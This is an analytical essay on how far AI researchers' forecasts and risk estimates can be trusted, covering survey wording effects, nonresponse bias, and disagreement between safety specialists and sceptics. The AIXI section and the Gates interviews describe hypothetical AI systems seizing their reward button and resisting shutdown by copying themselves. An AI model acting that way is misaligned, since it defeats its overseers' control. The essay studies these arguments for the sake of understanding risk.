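Such a pair may not be representative. A reader of Armstrong's post announcing the paper objected that Dreyfus is famous because he was partly right, so choosing him as a case makes outsiders look better than they are. Another reader replied that the Dartmouth proposal is famous too, even though it was badly wrong. Even so, to find out how often an outsider deserves a hearing, someone would have to collect the outside criticisms of 1965 that were simply mistaken, and those are the ones people are most likely to have forgotten.

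## What do surveys of AI researchers show about their judgement?

Surveys include researchers who would never publish a predicted date, so they should represent the field's beliefs better than a collection of published predictions does. It is harder to tell whether those beliefs are accurate, because most of the predicted events haven't happened yet. But researchers with solid grounds for a forecast should give roughly the same answer when a question is reworded. We can check whether they do, because AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions four times since 2016, using several wordings each time.

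### Who gets an invitation

The people who run a survey decide who counts as an expert by choosing whom to invite. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to find out what probability "the best experts" gave to high-level machine intelligence. The respondents expected machines to progress from there to superintelligence in less than 30 years. When surveyors pool several groups, enlarging one or adding another can change the "expert" answer even if nobody's opinion has changed.

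AI Impacts instead selects people who have recently published at a leading venue. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 it has used six venues. Anyone can check who meets this rule, but choosing it still involves a judgement about who counts as an expert. Under this rule, AI Impacts asks a researcher who has published a paper on image recognition when machines will outperform people at everything, but doesn't ask an economist who has studied automation for twenty years.

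Other surveys have used different criteria for who counts as an expert. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, researchers at MIT assembled a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, including policy advisers and governance specialists. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, whereas AI Impacts asks about human extinction or something comparable. The panel's estimates therefore can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' findings, though they sound far more alarming.

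These are the four AI Impacts surveys:

| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The response rate for 2022 implies about 4,300 invitations, and in 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people. For the newest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, it sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, where Grace and colleagues have 2060. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*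 calls the newest survey the largest of its time, which can't be right, since the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.)

AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, so the most recent answers in the series were already 21 months old. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller, more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. HLMI is a stricter standard because it covers every task, so the two surveys' results may be compatible.

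The organisers acknowledge a growing weakness in the invitation rule. The companies that build the most advanced systems now publish less at these venues, so their researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth driven by AI that improves itself. If that holds more widely, a survey with a full share of company researchers would probably give earlier dates. It would also include more people with a financial interest in the answer.

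### Every task and every job

The last two columns of the table differ by 56 to 104 years, although they describe almost the same event. Grace and colleagues asked one random subset of respondents about HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another about "full automation of labor", which requires machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, and both excluded jobs such as serving on a jury, where being human matters in itself.

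An occupation is made up of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, plans operations, cuts, stitches and talks to families. If machines can do every one of those things better and more cheaply than a person, it is hard to see what remains of the occupation that they can't do. Full automation should therefore be feasible by the time HLMI is, if not before. For any year t,

P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

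In 2023 the respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Full automation should come no later than HLMI, so it should have had at least a 50% chance by 2047 as well. Instead they gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI.

The survey assigned the two questions at random, and received 1,714 answers to the one about HLMI and 774 to the one about occupations. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from a difference between the people who answered each question, but it doesn't show that any particular researcher held contradictory views.

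Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they thought would be among the last. It seems plausible that this second difference matters a good deal, because someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind, while "every task" is an abstraction.

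Even if that explanation is right, we wouldn't know which answer to prefer. Thinking about particular jobs might make people more realistic, or it might make them fix on one hard case. Either way, most respondents can't have had a settled view of when machines will be able to do all human work, because asking about jobs first wouldn't move a settled view by decades. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 round "full of contradictions", which is fair on this point.

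Changes over time are a little more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date 48 years earlier. Both moved earlier again in 2024. So researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the full automation date 28 years later, so even the direction of the change depended on the question.

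### Asking for a year or for a probability

The wording of the HLMI question itself also matters. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would arrive within three given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

Both formats describe the same curve, so someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years can say so in either. Yet in 2023, the people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away (about 2040), while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away (about 2057). Responses to the 2016 and 2022 surveys differed in the same direction.

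The published date of 2047 combines answers from both halves of the sample, and few respondents may have given a date close to it. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average probability reached 50%. If half the respondents were 95% sure that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2047 and the other half gave that a 5% chance, the average would be 50% and the published date would be 2047, even though no respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by then.

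Grace and colleagues also tried a third approach, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If someone with ten years in the area answers "a third", the whole distance would take thirty years at that rate, leaving twenty. The median projection was 19 years. This method assumes a constant rate of progress, though 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

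One survey in one month produced estimates of 17, 19, 34 and 93 years until something like human-level AI. A journalist or official who wants "the researchers' date" can honestly quote any of them. Grace and colleagues sensibly conclude that when seemingly unimportant changes in wording have such large effects, even the average answer to a question may be a poor guide to the truth.

### Forecasts about single tasks

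AI Impacts also asks about narrower achievements. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a good high-school history essay, and building a payment website from scratch. Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of them, so each task got about 250 estimates. Forecasts like these should be the best test of the researchers' judgement, because many of them can be checked within a few years.

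Forecasts of when AI will be able to do particular tasks are harder to score than they look. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not anyone tries. A company can settle the question by showing a machine folding laundry to the required standard, but if nobody does, the task may be too hard or the laboratories may have other priorities. AI Impacts also kept every task from the 2016 survey on its 2023 list, including any that AI could arguably do already. A researcher in 2023 who gave a future date for writing a high-school essay might have missed what chatbots could do, or might have had a stricter idea of a good essay.

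Revisions to the forecasts still provide some evidence. If the 2016 respondents had judged the tasks well, later and better-informed respondents should have moved some dates earlier and others later. Of the 18 tasks from 2016, 15 had later dates in the later surveys and three had earlier ones. The 2016 respondents therefore seem to have been too optimistic about many specific tasks, unless the later respondents were slow to notice what AI had achieved. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, however, 21 of the 32 tasks included in both moved earlier, and the average date moved one year earlier.

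The researchers may have been too cautious about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. The *AI Index*, an annual review of the field, reported in April 2024 that AI still trailed humans at competition-level mathematics. Three months later AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition problems differ from research theorems because someone already knows the answers, but the result made the predicted 20-year gap between novels and theorems seem less likely.

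Many of the 2023 forecasts can't be checked yet. The respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build the payment website, and fine-tune a language model without help, by 2028. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If 2027 passes without HLMI, that outcome will be consistent with their forecast, but also with a forecast of 1%, and a single outcome can't show which was more accurate.

In the surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. This counts against the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, although the last two figures are close to twenty.

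### The researchers who did not answer

A response rate of 10% or 15% means that most of the invited researchers did not respond. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have "extremely bad" long-run results for humanity, such as extinction. Those respondents were only about 9% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. Any claim about the researchers who did not respond assumes that they resemble those who did.

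In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a 2024 forum post about the results, one commenter worried about bias and about the $138,000 that AI Impacts had apparently paid to respondents. The commenter suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offering each $100 instead of $50, which would cost less than the 2023 payments unless more than a third replied. The proposal makes statistical sense because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If people with one opinion are more likely to answer, the results will be skewed even with 20,000 invitations. Paul Christiano replied by asking for a numerical estimate of the likely bias.

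Katja Grace responded to these complaints in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. On the response rate, she cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median of 26% but suggested about 10% for surveys with over 20,000 invitations. The rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. AI Impacts therefore did about as well as others do, which is a reason not to single it out, but the people who answered may still be unrepresentative.

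Her other evidence is more useful:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any.
- About 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have walked out when they came to extinction.
- Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.
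- People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their absence makes the published results look calmer.
- Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

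The most persuasive of these results comes from researchers who had barely thought about the subject. They are unlikely to have joined a survey to raise the alarm about superhuman machines, so their answers are strong evidence that worried activists did not produce the 5% median.

It doesn't rule out sceptics who stayed away. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that something like 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions. Grace thinks that is unlikely and says that the effect would be small anyway. A rough calculation shows how small. Take 100 invited researchers, of whom 15 answer. Suppose 10% of the other 85, or 8.5 people, refuse because they consider the risk to be zero, and everyone else would answer as the respondents did. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave less than 5% to extremely bad outcomes. The share of all 100 who would give less than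 5% is then

8.5 + 0.42 × 91.5 ≈ 47.

That is still under half, so the median stays at 5% or more. But if about 16% of the non-respondents were such sceptics, the share would pass 50% and the median would drop below 5%. Grace's claim therefore holds under her own estimate, but not by a large margin. Her poll isn't enough to settle the matter, because only twelve people gave their reasons for declining, and two of them cited concerns about what such research leads to.

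In 2019, another team surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, and 524 of 2,652 responded (about 20%). The median respondent gave a 2% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The difference may come from the year or from who replied, but it suggests that the 5% should be read as "a few per cent" rather than as a measurement.

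### Does the question put the number in people's heads?

Another objection, relayed in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that asking researchers for a probability of extinction inherently promotes the idea. The article also connected the survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly emphasizes catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have an interest in such risks, paid for the work. Grace answers that she has little reason to please anyone because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that she spent much of it on payments meant to reduce bias.

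How a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of AI risk. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. A researcher who answers "5%" may therefore mean only that the outcome is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

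AI Impacts replies that a person who believes in a chance of 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1 and not 5. That is a good answer to a worry about rounding. It's less convincing if people have no definite belief to round. Grace's other reply is better: respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, whereas one would expect reflection to lower them if the 5% were only a slip. (What those people know, and whether it should count for more, is a separate dispute.)

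AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by asking three versions of the question. In 2023, the median probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that this outcome resulted from human inability to control advanced AI, and 5% when it specified the next 100 years. These medians are much closer together than the dates for HLMI.

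In both 2022 and 2023, survey respondents gave a higher median probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances of any kind. This is a mistake, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Presumably naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The error is only a few percentage points, but that is enough to double an estimate of 5%.

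### How far apart the answers on extinction are

In the newest survey, the median answer to the general question rose to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio also reports the three versions together, with 1,489 answers and a mean of 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

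The press tends to reduce such a distribution to a single figure. After the 2023 survey, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that the leading AI scientists put the chance at 5%. That was the median answer; some respondents said zero and others more than half. The headline also left out disempowerment, which may be most of what respondents had in mind. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, but suspects that the share is low.

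These answers are so far apart that many of the researchers must be badly wrong about what the evidence supports. If the evidence justifies a probability below 10%, the 26% who said 25% or more are at least 15 percentage points too high. If it justifies 25% or more, nearly half the field is at least 15 points too low. If it justifies something in between, people at both ends are wrong by smaller amounts. An outsider therefore has little reason to adopt a researcher's number on the strength of that researcher's position, because an equally qualified colleague will give a very different one.

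The vagueness of the question doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because experts also disagreed about a technical question that has a deadline and will get a clear answer. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey about whether AI will, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%.

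Averaging the researchers' answers helps only if their errors cancel out, and nothing in the surveys shows that they do. In a 2022 study, superforecasters' median estimate was far lower than AI experts', so the errors of at least one group don't cancel out.

The answers are evidence of what researchers believe, and they show that some people who work on AI do worry about it destroying humanity, contrary to what people used to say. Optimists share this concern. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most researchers are individually uncertain, rather than belonging to one of two confident camps.

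Researchers agree more on the need for safety research than on slowing AI progress as a remedy. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But when AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Most of them also worry more about other risks than about extinction. Some 83% thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI whose makers had set its goals wrongly.

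## Do AI safety specialists know something that other AI researchers do not?

AI researchers with similar qualifications give very different probabilities of human extinction from AI. Many AI safety specialists think low estimates often reflect a lack of knowledge, because most researchers have never studied how an advanced system could go wrong. Sceptics think the estimates differ because people who already worry about AI are more likely to become safety specialists. Both explanations could be partly true.

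### Reading AIXI's equations

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that judging which AI designs are safe is a specialised skill, which people build up over years of study and practice. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. Karnofsky had criticised the institute for neglecting the difference between an AI agent, which acts in the world, and an AI tool such as Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky took Karnofsky to be implying that nobody would need Friendly AI specialists if AI took the form of tools.

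His main example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Nobody could run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power, but a trained reader can work out from the equations what it would do. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a number, its reward, and then picks an action. To predict what will happen next, it considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It discards the programs that don't fit what it has received so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. AIXI then scores every possible plan:

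score of a plan = sum over the remaining programs of (2^−L × the total reward the program predicts under that plan).

It takes the first action of the plan with the highest score.

Suppose a person presses a button to give AIXI one point of reward whenever it does something useful. Over the next 1,000 steps, useful work might earn 500 points. But AIXI may have learned enough that its most heavily weighted programs predict it could take control of the button in 100 steps and press it on each of the remaining 900. AIXI chooses the second plan because it earns 900 points, and the formula contains only reward, not the useful work the person wanted.

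Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI specialist sees from the equations for AIXI, a theoretical AI agent, that it will try to seize its reward channel. Someone who had read only an English description, such as "an agent that learns to maximise its reward", might picture a diligent student. The specialist also notices that the equations put AIXI outside the world it is predicting. AIXI therefore can't take into account that its hardware is part of that world, and it might destroy that hardware, for example by dropping an anvil on it.

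Karnofsky suggested in the comments that someone could have AIXI print its plan instead of carrying it out, and adjust the program until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that the programs AIXI considers need not describe the world in terms that a person would recognise. A designer can therefore tell AIXI to produce a certain pattern in its inputs, but not to achieve something outside them, such as curing a patient. He also thought it would be hard to get a useful explanation of the plan, because a tool could never finish listing every consequence and would need information about what people care about to pick out the important ones. For example, it would have to mention that a plan for freeing up computer storage would erase everyone's music.

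The AIXI example is good evidence that the skill exists, because the conclusion follows from the mathematics but is easy to miss in a verbal description. It's weaker evidence that only safety specialists have the skill, since a good AI theorist can apparently see the problem without specializing in safety. Yudkowsky claimed that Hutter had come to accept, after discussions with people from the institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. One commenter reported that Hutter denied ever saying so, but another pointed to a passage on the issue in Hutter's book and to two papers from 2011 that treat it more formally.

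### What an outsider could check

One objection is that an outsider can't tell a specialist who has found a real flaw from one who only sounds convincing. Some readers of the exchange had this trouble. One felt like an "everyman watching a political debate", whose opinion shifted with each sensible-sounding point. Another could follow only the simplified version, so had to judge partly by presentation and style.

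Even Karnofsky, who was well informed, may have conceded too much to Yudkowsky. A commenter with some technical knowledge argued that people could inspect AIXI's programs much more easily than Yudkowsky had claimed, by sampling the programs and studying what they predict. The commenter contested the point because Karnofsky seemed to have trusted Yudkowsky's expertise and given up an important part of his own argument.

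Yudkowsky partly conceded the objection. He compared the situation to Karnofsky's own work, in which a donor might hear for the first time about marginal utility (roughly, how much good one more dollar would do). He agreed that such a donor would have trouble working out who knows something useful, but added that donors who follow only their feelings are still making a mistake. Similarly, he argued, an outsider's uncertainty about whether the Singularity Institute is doing good work is no reason to believe that its work is bad or that the world doesn't need such specialists.

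The concession matters more than he allowed. His remedy was to explain to a neutral judge how the mathematics of a proposed design would lead to disaster. This works for AIXI because its formula specifies exactly what it pursues. The neural networks behind today's AI systems have no such formula, so a judge would find it harder to check a specialist's claims about their goals.

Karnofsky also doubted that experts could make an advanced AI safe by checking it, and put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90% even after a careful check. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people would all miss the danger. A commenter gave a reason to doubt expert checks, which was that an encryption scheme can fail even after a hundred cryptographers have checked the proof that it is secure. For example, the proof may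 ignore how long the computer takes to do the calculation, and that timing can reveal the secret key. Cryptographers find out about such failures when somebody breaks a scheme, but in 2012 safety specialists had no advanced AI on which to test their claims.

### Had other researchers met the arguments?

If specialists are worried because of what they know, researchers who learn the same arguments should become more worried. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts at about the time of the 2012 exchange, starting in 2011 and probably finishing in 2012, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014). Twenty of them gave full numerical answers about when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance.

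Kruel also asked how likely human extinction was if someone built AI badly, meaning a self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved safe. Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes put the probability at zero and called the idea "ludicrous", Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%, and Peter Gacs said near 1%. Michael Dyer was an exception. He was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and he thought their survival would depend on whether the robots decided to keep some of them.

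Half of those who gave dates thought advanced AI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2035, so these people weren't calm because they thought it was centuries away. Some may have been answering a different worry from the one the specialists had. William Uther, for example, said he didn't think "Terminator"-style machines were very likely to run amok, but AIXI would be dangerous without the malice such films portray. J. Storrs Hall, however, knew the institute's arguments, so unfamiliarity can't explain why he told Kruel that extinction was unlikely though not inconceivable. Yudkowsky named him among the critics who had written that the institute's pursuit of Friendly AI was silly.

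Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, tested the idea more directly by presenting the arguments to researchers and asking what they thought. Gates (2022) interviewed 86 people with papers at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences for 40 to 60 minutes each. Most were men and senior graduate students in the United States or Europe. The invitation didn't mention risks from advanced AI. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and some of them couldn't have defined it.

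Ten years after Yudkowsky's reply, most people in this sample didn't know the field's central term. Their answers after hearing the arguments are more informative. Gates first asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Many agreed, partly because they had seen similar problems in existing systems. Others thought that designers would use better methods in future or that ordinary progress would solve the problem.

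They were more sceptical about instrumental incentives, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Some said people could physically stop it, but Gates answered that a system as clever as a human would foresee this and might copy itself across the internet. Some suggested not telling the AI that it could be shut down, but Gates thought it would discover this by itself. Others said nobody can predict how future systems will fail until they are closer. Gates sympathised with this last objection, since people who worried about AI in the 1950s could hardly have prepared for methods not yet invented.

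Many researchers therefore hadn't heard the arguments for AI risk, and some still disagreed after hearing them. We can't say how many disagreed, because Gates's interim results didn't include counts of agreement. Gates believed in the risk and argued back, so the interviews weren't a neutral test. An hour-long interview is also too short to teach a subject that is supposed to take years to learn.

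During a talk about the interviews, Gates put the same questions to the audience, who typed their answers into a chat window. They agreed with the arguments more readily than the researchers had. This could be because people who attend a talk on how researchers see AI are more worried than most, or because the audience had just listened to Gates explain the case for existential risk for more than 20 minutes.

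### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

The next study measured what researchers knew and what they believed in the same survey. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 people in the final sample, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with four safety concepts:

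| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising and evaluating systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
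| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The abstract says that 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Low scores don't prove much by themselves, because 41% also knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard idea in statistical machine learning. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some of these ordinary machine-learning topics.

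The respondents' opinions formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, and tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. People who saw AI as a tool knew less about safety research. For example, 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% is about four people.

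Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlations give this limited support. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. The strongest, −0.30, was between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people can always turn AI off. Squaring it shows that differences in familiarity go with only 9% of the variation in that belief. In the survey's appendix, a correlation of 0.22 only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only four of the 15 correlations between the first three concepts and these beliefs are at least that large. (Field's chart marks smaller ones as significant too, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of this size.)

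Familiarity with the specialists' vocabulary was also almost uncorrelated with agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the three correlations were −0.06, 0.06 and 0.09). About 77% of the whole sample agreed.

The safety researchers themselves may have produced much of the pattern. They know the terms because of their job, and they had very different opinions from everyone else about control. If a group makes up a share p of a sample, and its averages differ from everyone else's by a on one measure and b on another, the difference contributes p(1 − p)ab to the covariance. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns this into a correlation. Here p is 0.09, and the safety researchers were about 1.7 points less inclined to call the risks overstated, an answer with a standard deviation of 1.19. Suppose they scored 2 points higher on familiarity with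 instrumental convergence, which had a standard deviation of 1.3. (The last two numbers are guesses.) Then the correlation would be

0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18

even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among all the other respondents. The actual figure was −0.23. About ten people could therefore account for most of it.

### Who becomes a safety specialist?

Field's survey can't show whether the ten worried safety researchers became worried because they studied safety. Many of them came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and people who apply for an AI safety fellowship presumably already have some interest in the risk. Field also warns that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

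Interviews with specialists have the same problem. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) spoke to 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024, looking for a range of opinions and backgrounds. He acknowledges a selection bias, because everyone he asked already accepted to some degree that AI was an existential risk. Someone who had studied the arguments and found them weak would probably have been working on something else, and so would have been unlikely to be interviewed.

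An invented example shows why a correlation between knowledge and worry fits both explanations. Suppose a survey of 1,000 researchers finds this:

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had studied AI safety | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Had not | 60 | 855 | 7% |

The table could result from either of two histories, and a single survey can't show which one occurred. In the first, the 85 people who studied safety were initially no more worried than their colleagues, so about six of them were worried, and studying the arguments persuaded another 34. In the second, studying the arguments persuaded nobody. A hundred of the 1,000 were worried from the start, and 40 of them took up safety research, compared with only 45 of the other 900.

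Because of this self-selection, an outsider can't treat agreement among specialists as if each had begun with an open mind and arrived at the same answer. The specialists could still be right, and some may have entered the field because they understood a good argument earlier than other people did.

McLean found more opposition to the field's standard views among the safety specialists he interviewed than he had expected. Seven of the 17 accepted to some degree the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control, while two explicitly rejected it. Not every interview covered every topic, so the other eight didn't necessarily disagree. Some worried more about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. When he asked about the field's mistakes,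 they mentioned relying too much on theoretical arguments, being too insular and not thinking independently enough. These answers count somewhat in the specialists' favour, because such disagreement and self-criticism would be less likely in a field that only recruited believers and repeated a doctrine to them. But the complaints about insularity are also a reason to take the selection explanation seriously.

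Field avoided the problem of self-selection by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. If reading the arguments for a few minutes were enough to convert a sceptical researcher, the experiment should have had some chance of detecting it. But only 87 people got past the reading, too few to detect a small effect.

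### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave the 22 concerned and sceptical participants in its project much longer to consider the arguments. The project followed a 2022 tournament in which four months of discussion hadn't moved either side much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). This may have been because the tournament's participants hadn't engaged properly with the arguments about AI.

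For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people with very low estimates of AI risk and 11 with high ones. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The researchers asked them for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

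| Group medians | Sceptical | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

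The sceptics barely changed their estimates. The concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points, but not always because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

By the end of the project, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on it and still put the risk at about one in 800. This is a serious problem for the view that sceptics would agree if they only knew the arguments.

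This kind of stubbornness is common in other sciences. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked on joint studies with people they disagreed with. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. So the continued disagreement between the two groups in the AI project doesn't show that either was unusually closed-minded.

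The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, mostly by 2030, would change their estimate of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who puts the risk at 25%. This person thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it will be no, which would raise it to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the present estimate:

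0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The estimates a person might hold after a crux is resolved should average out to their current estimate, weighted by how likely each one is. Otherwise, the person would already have a reason to change it. A good crux doesn't alter that average, but it makes a large change likely in one direction or the other.

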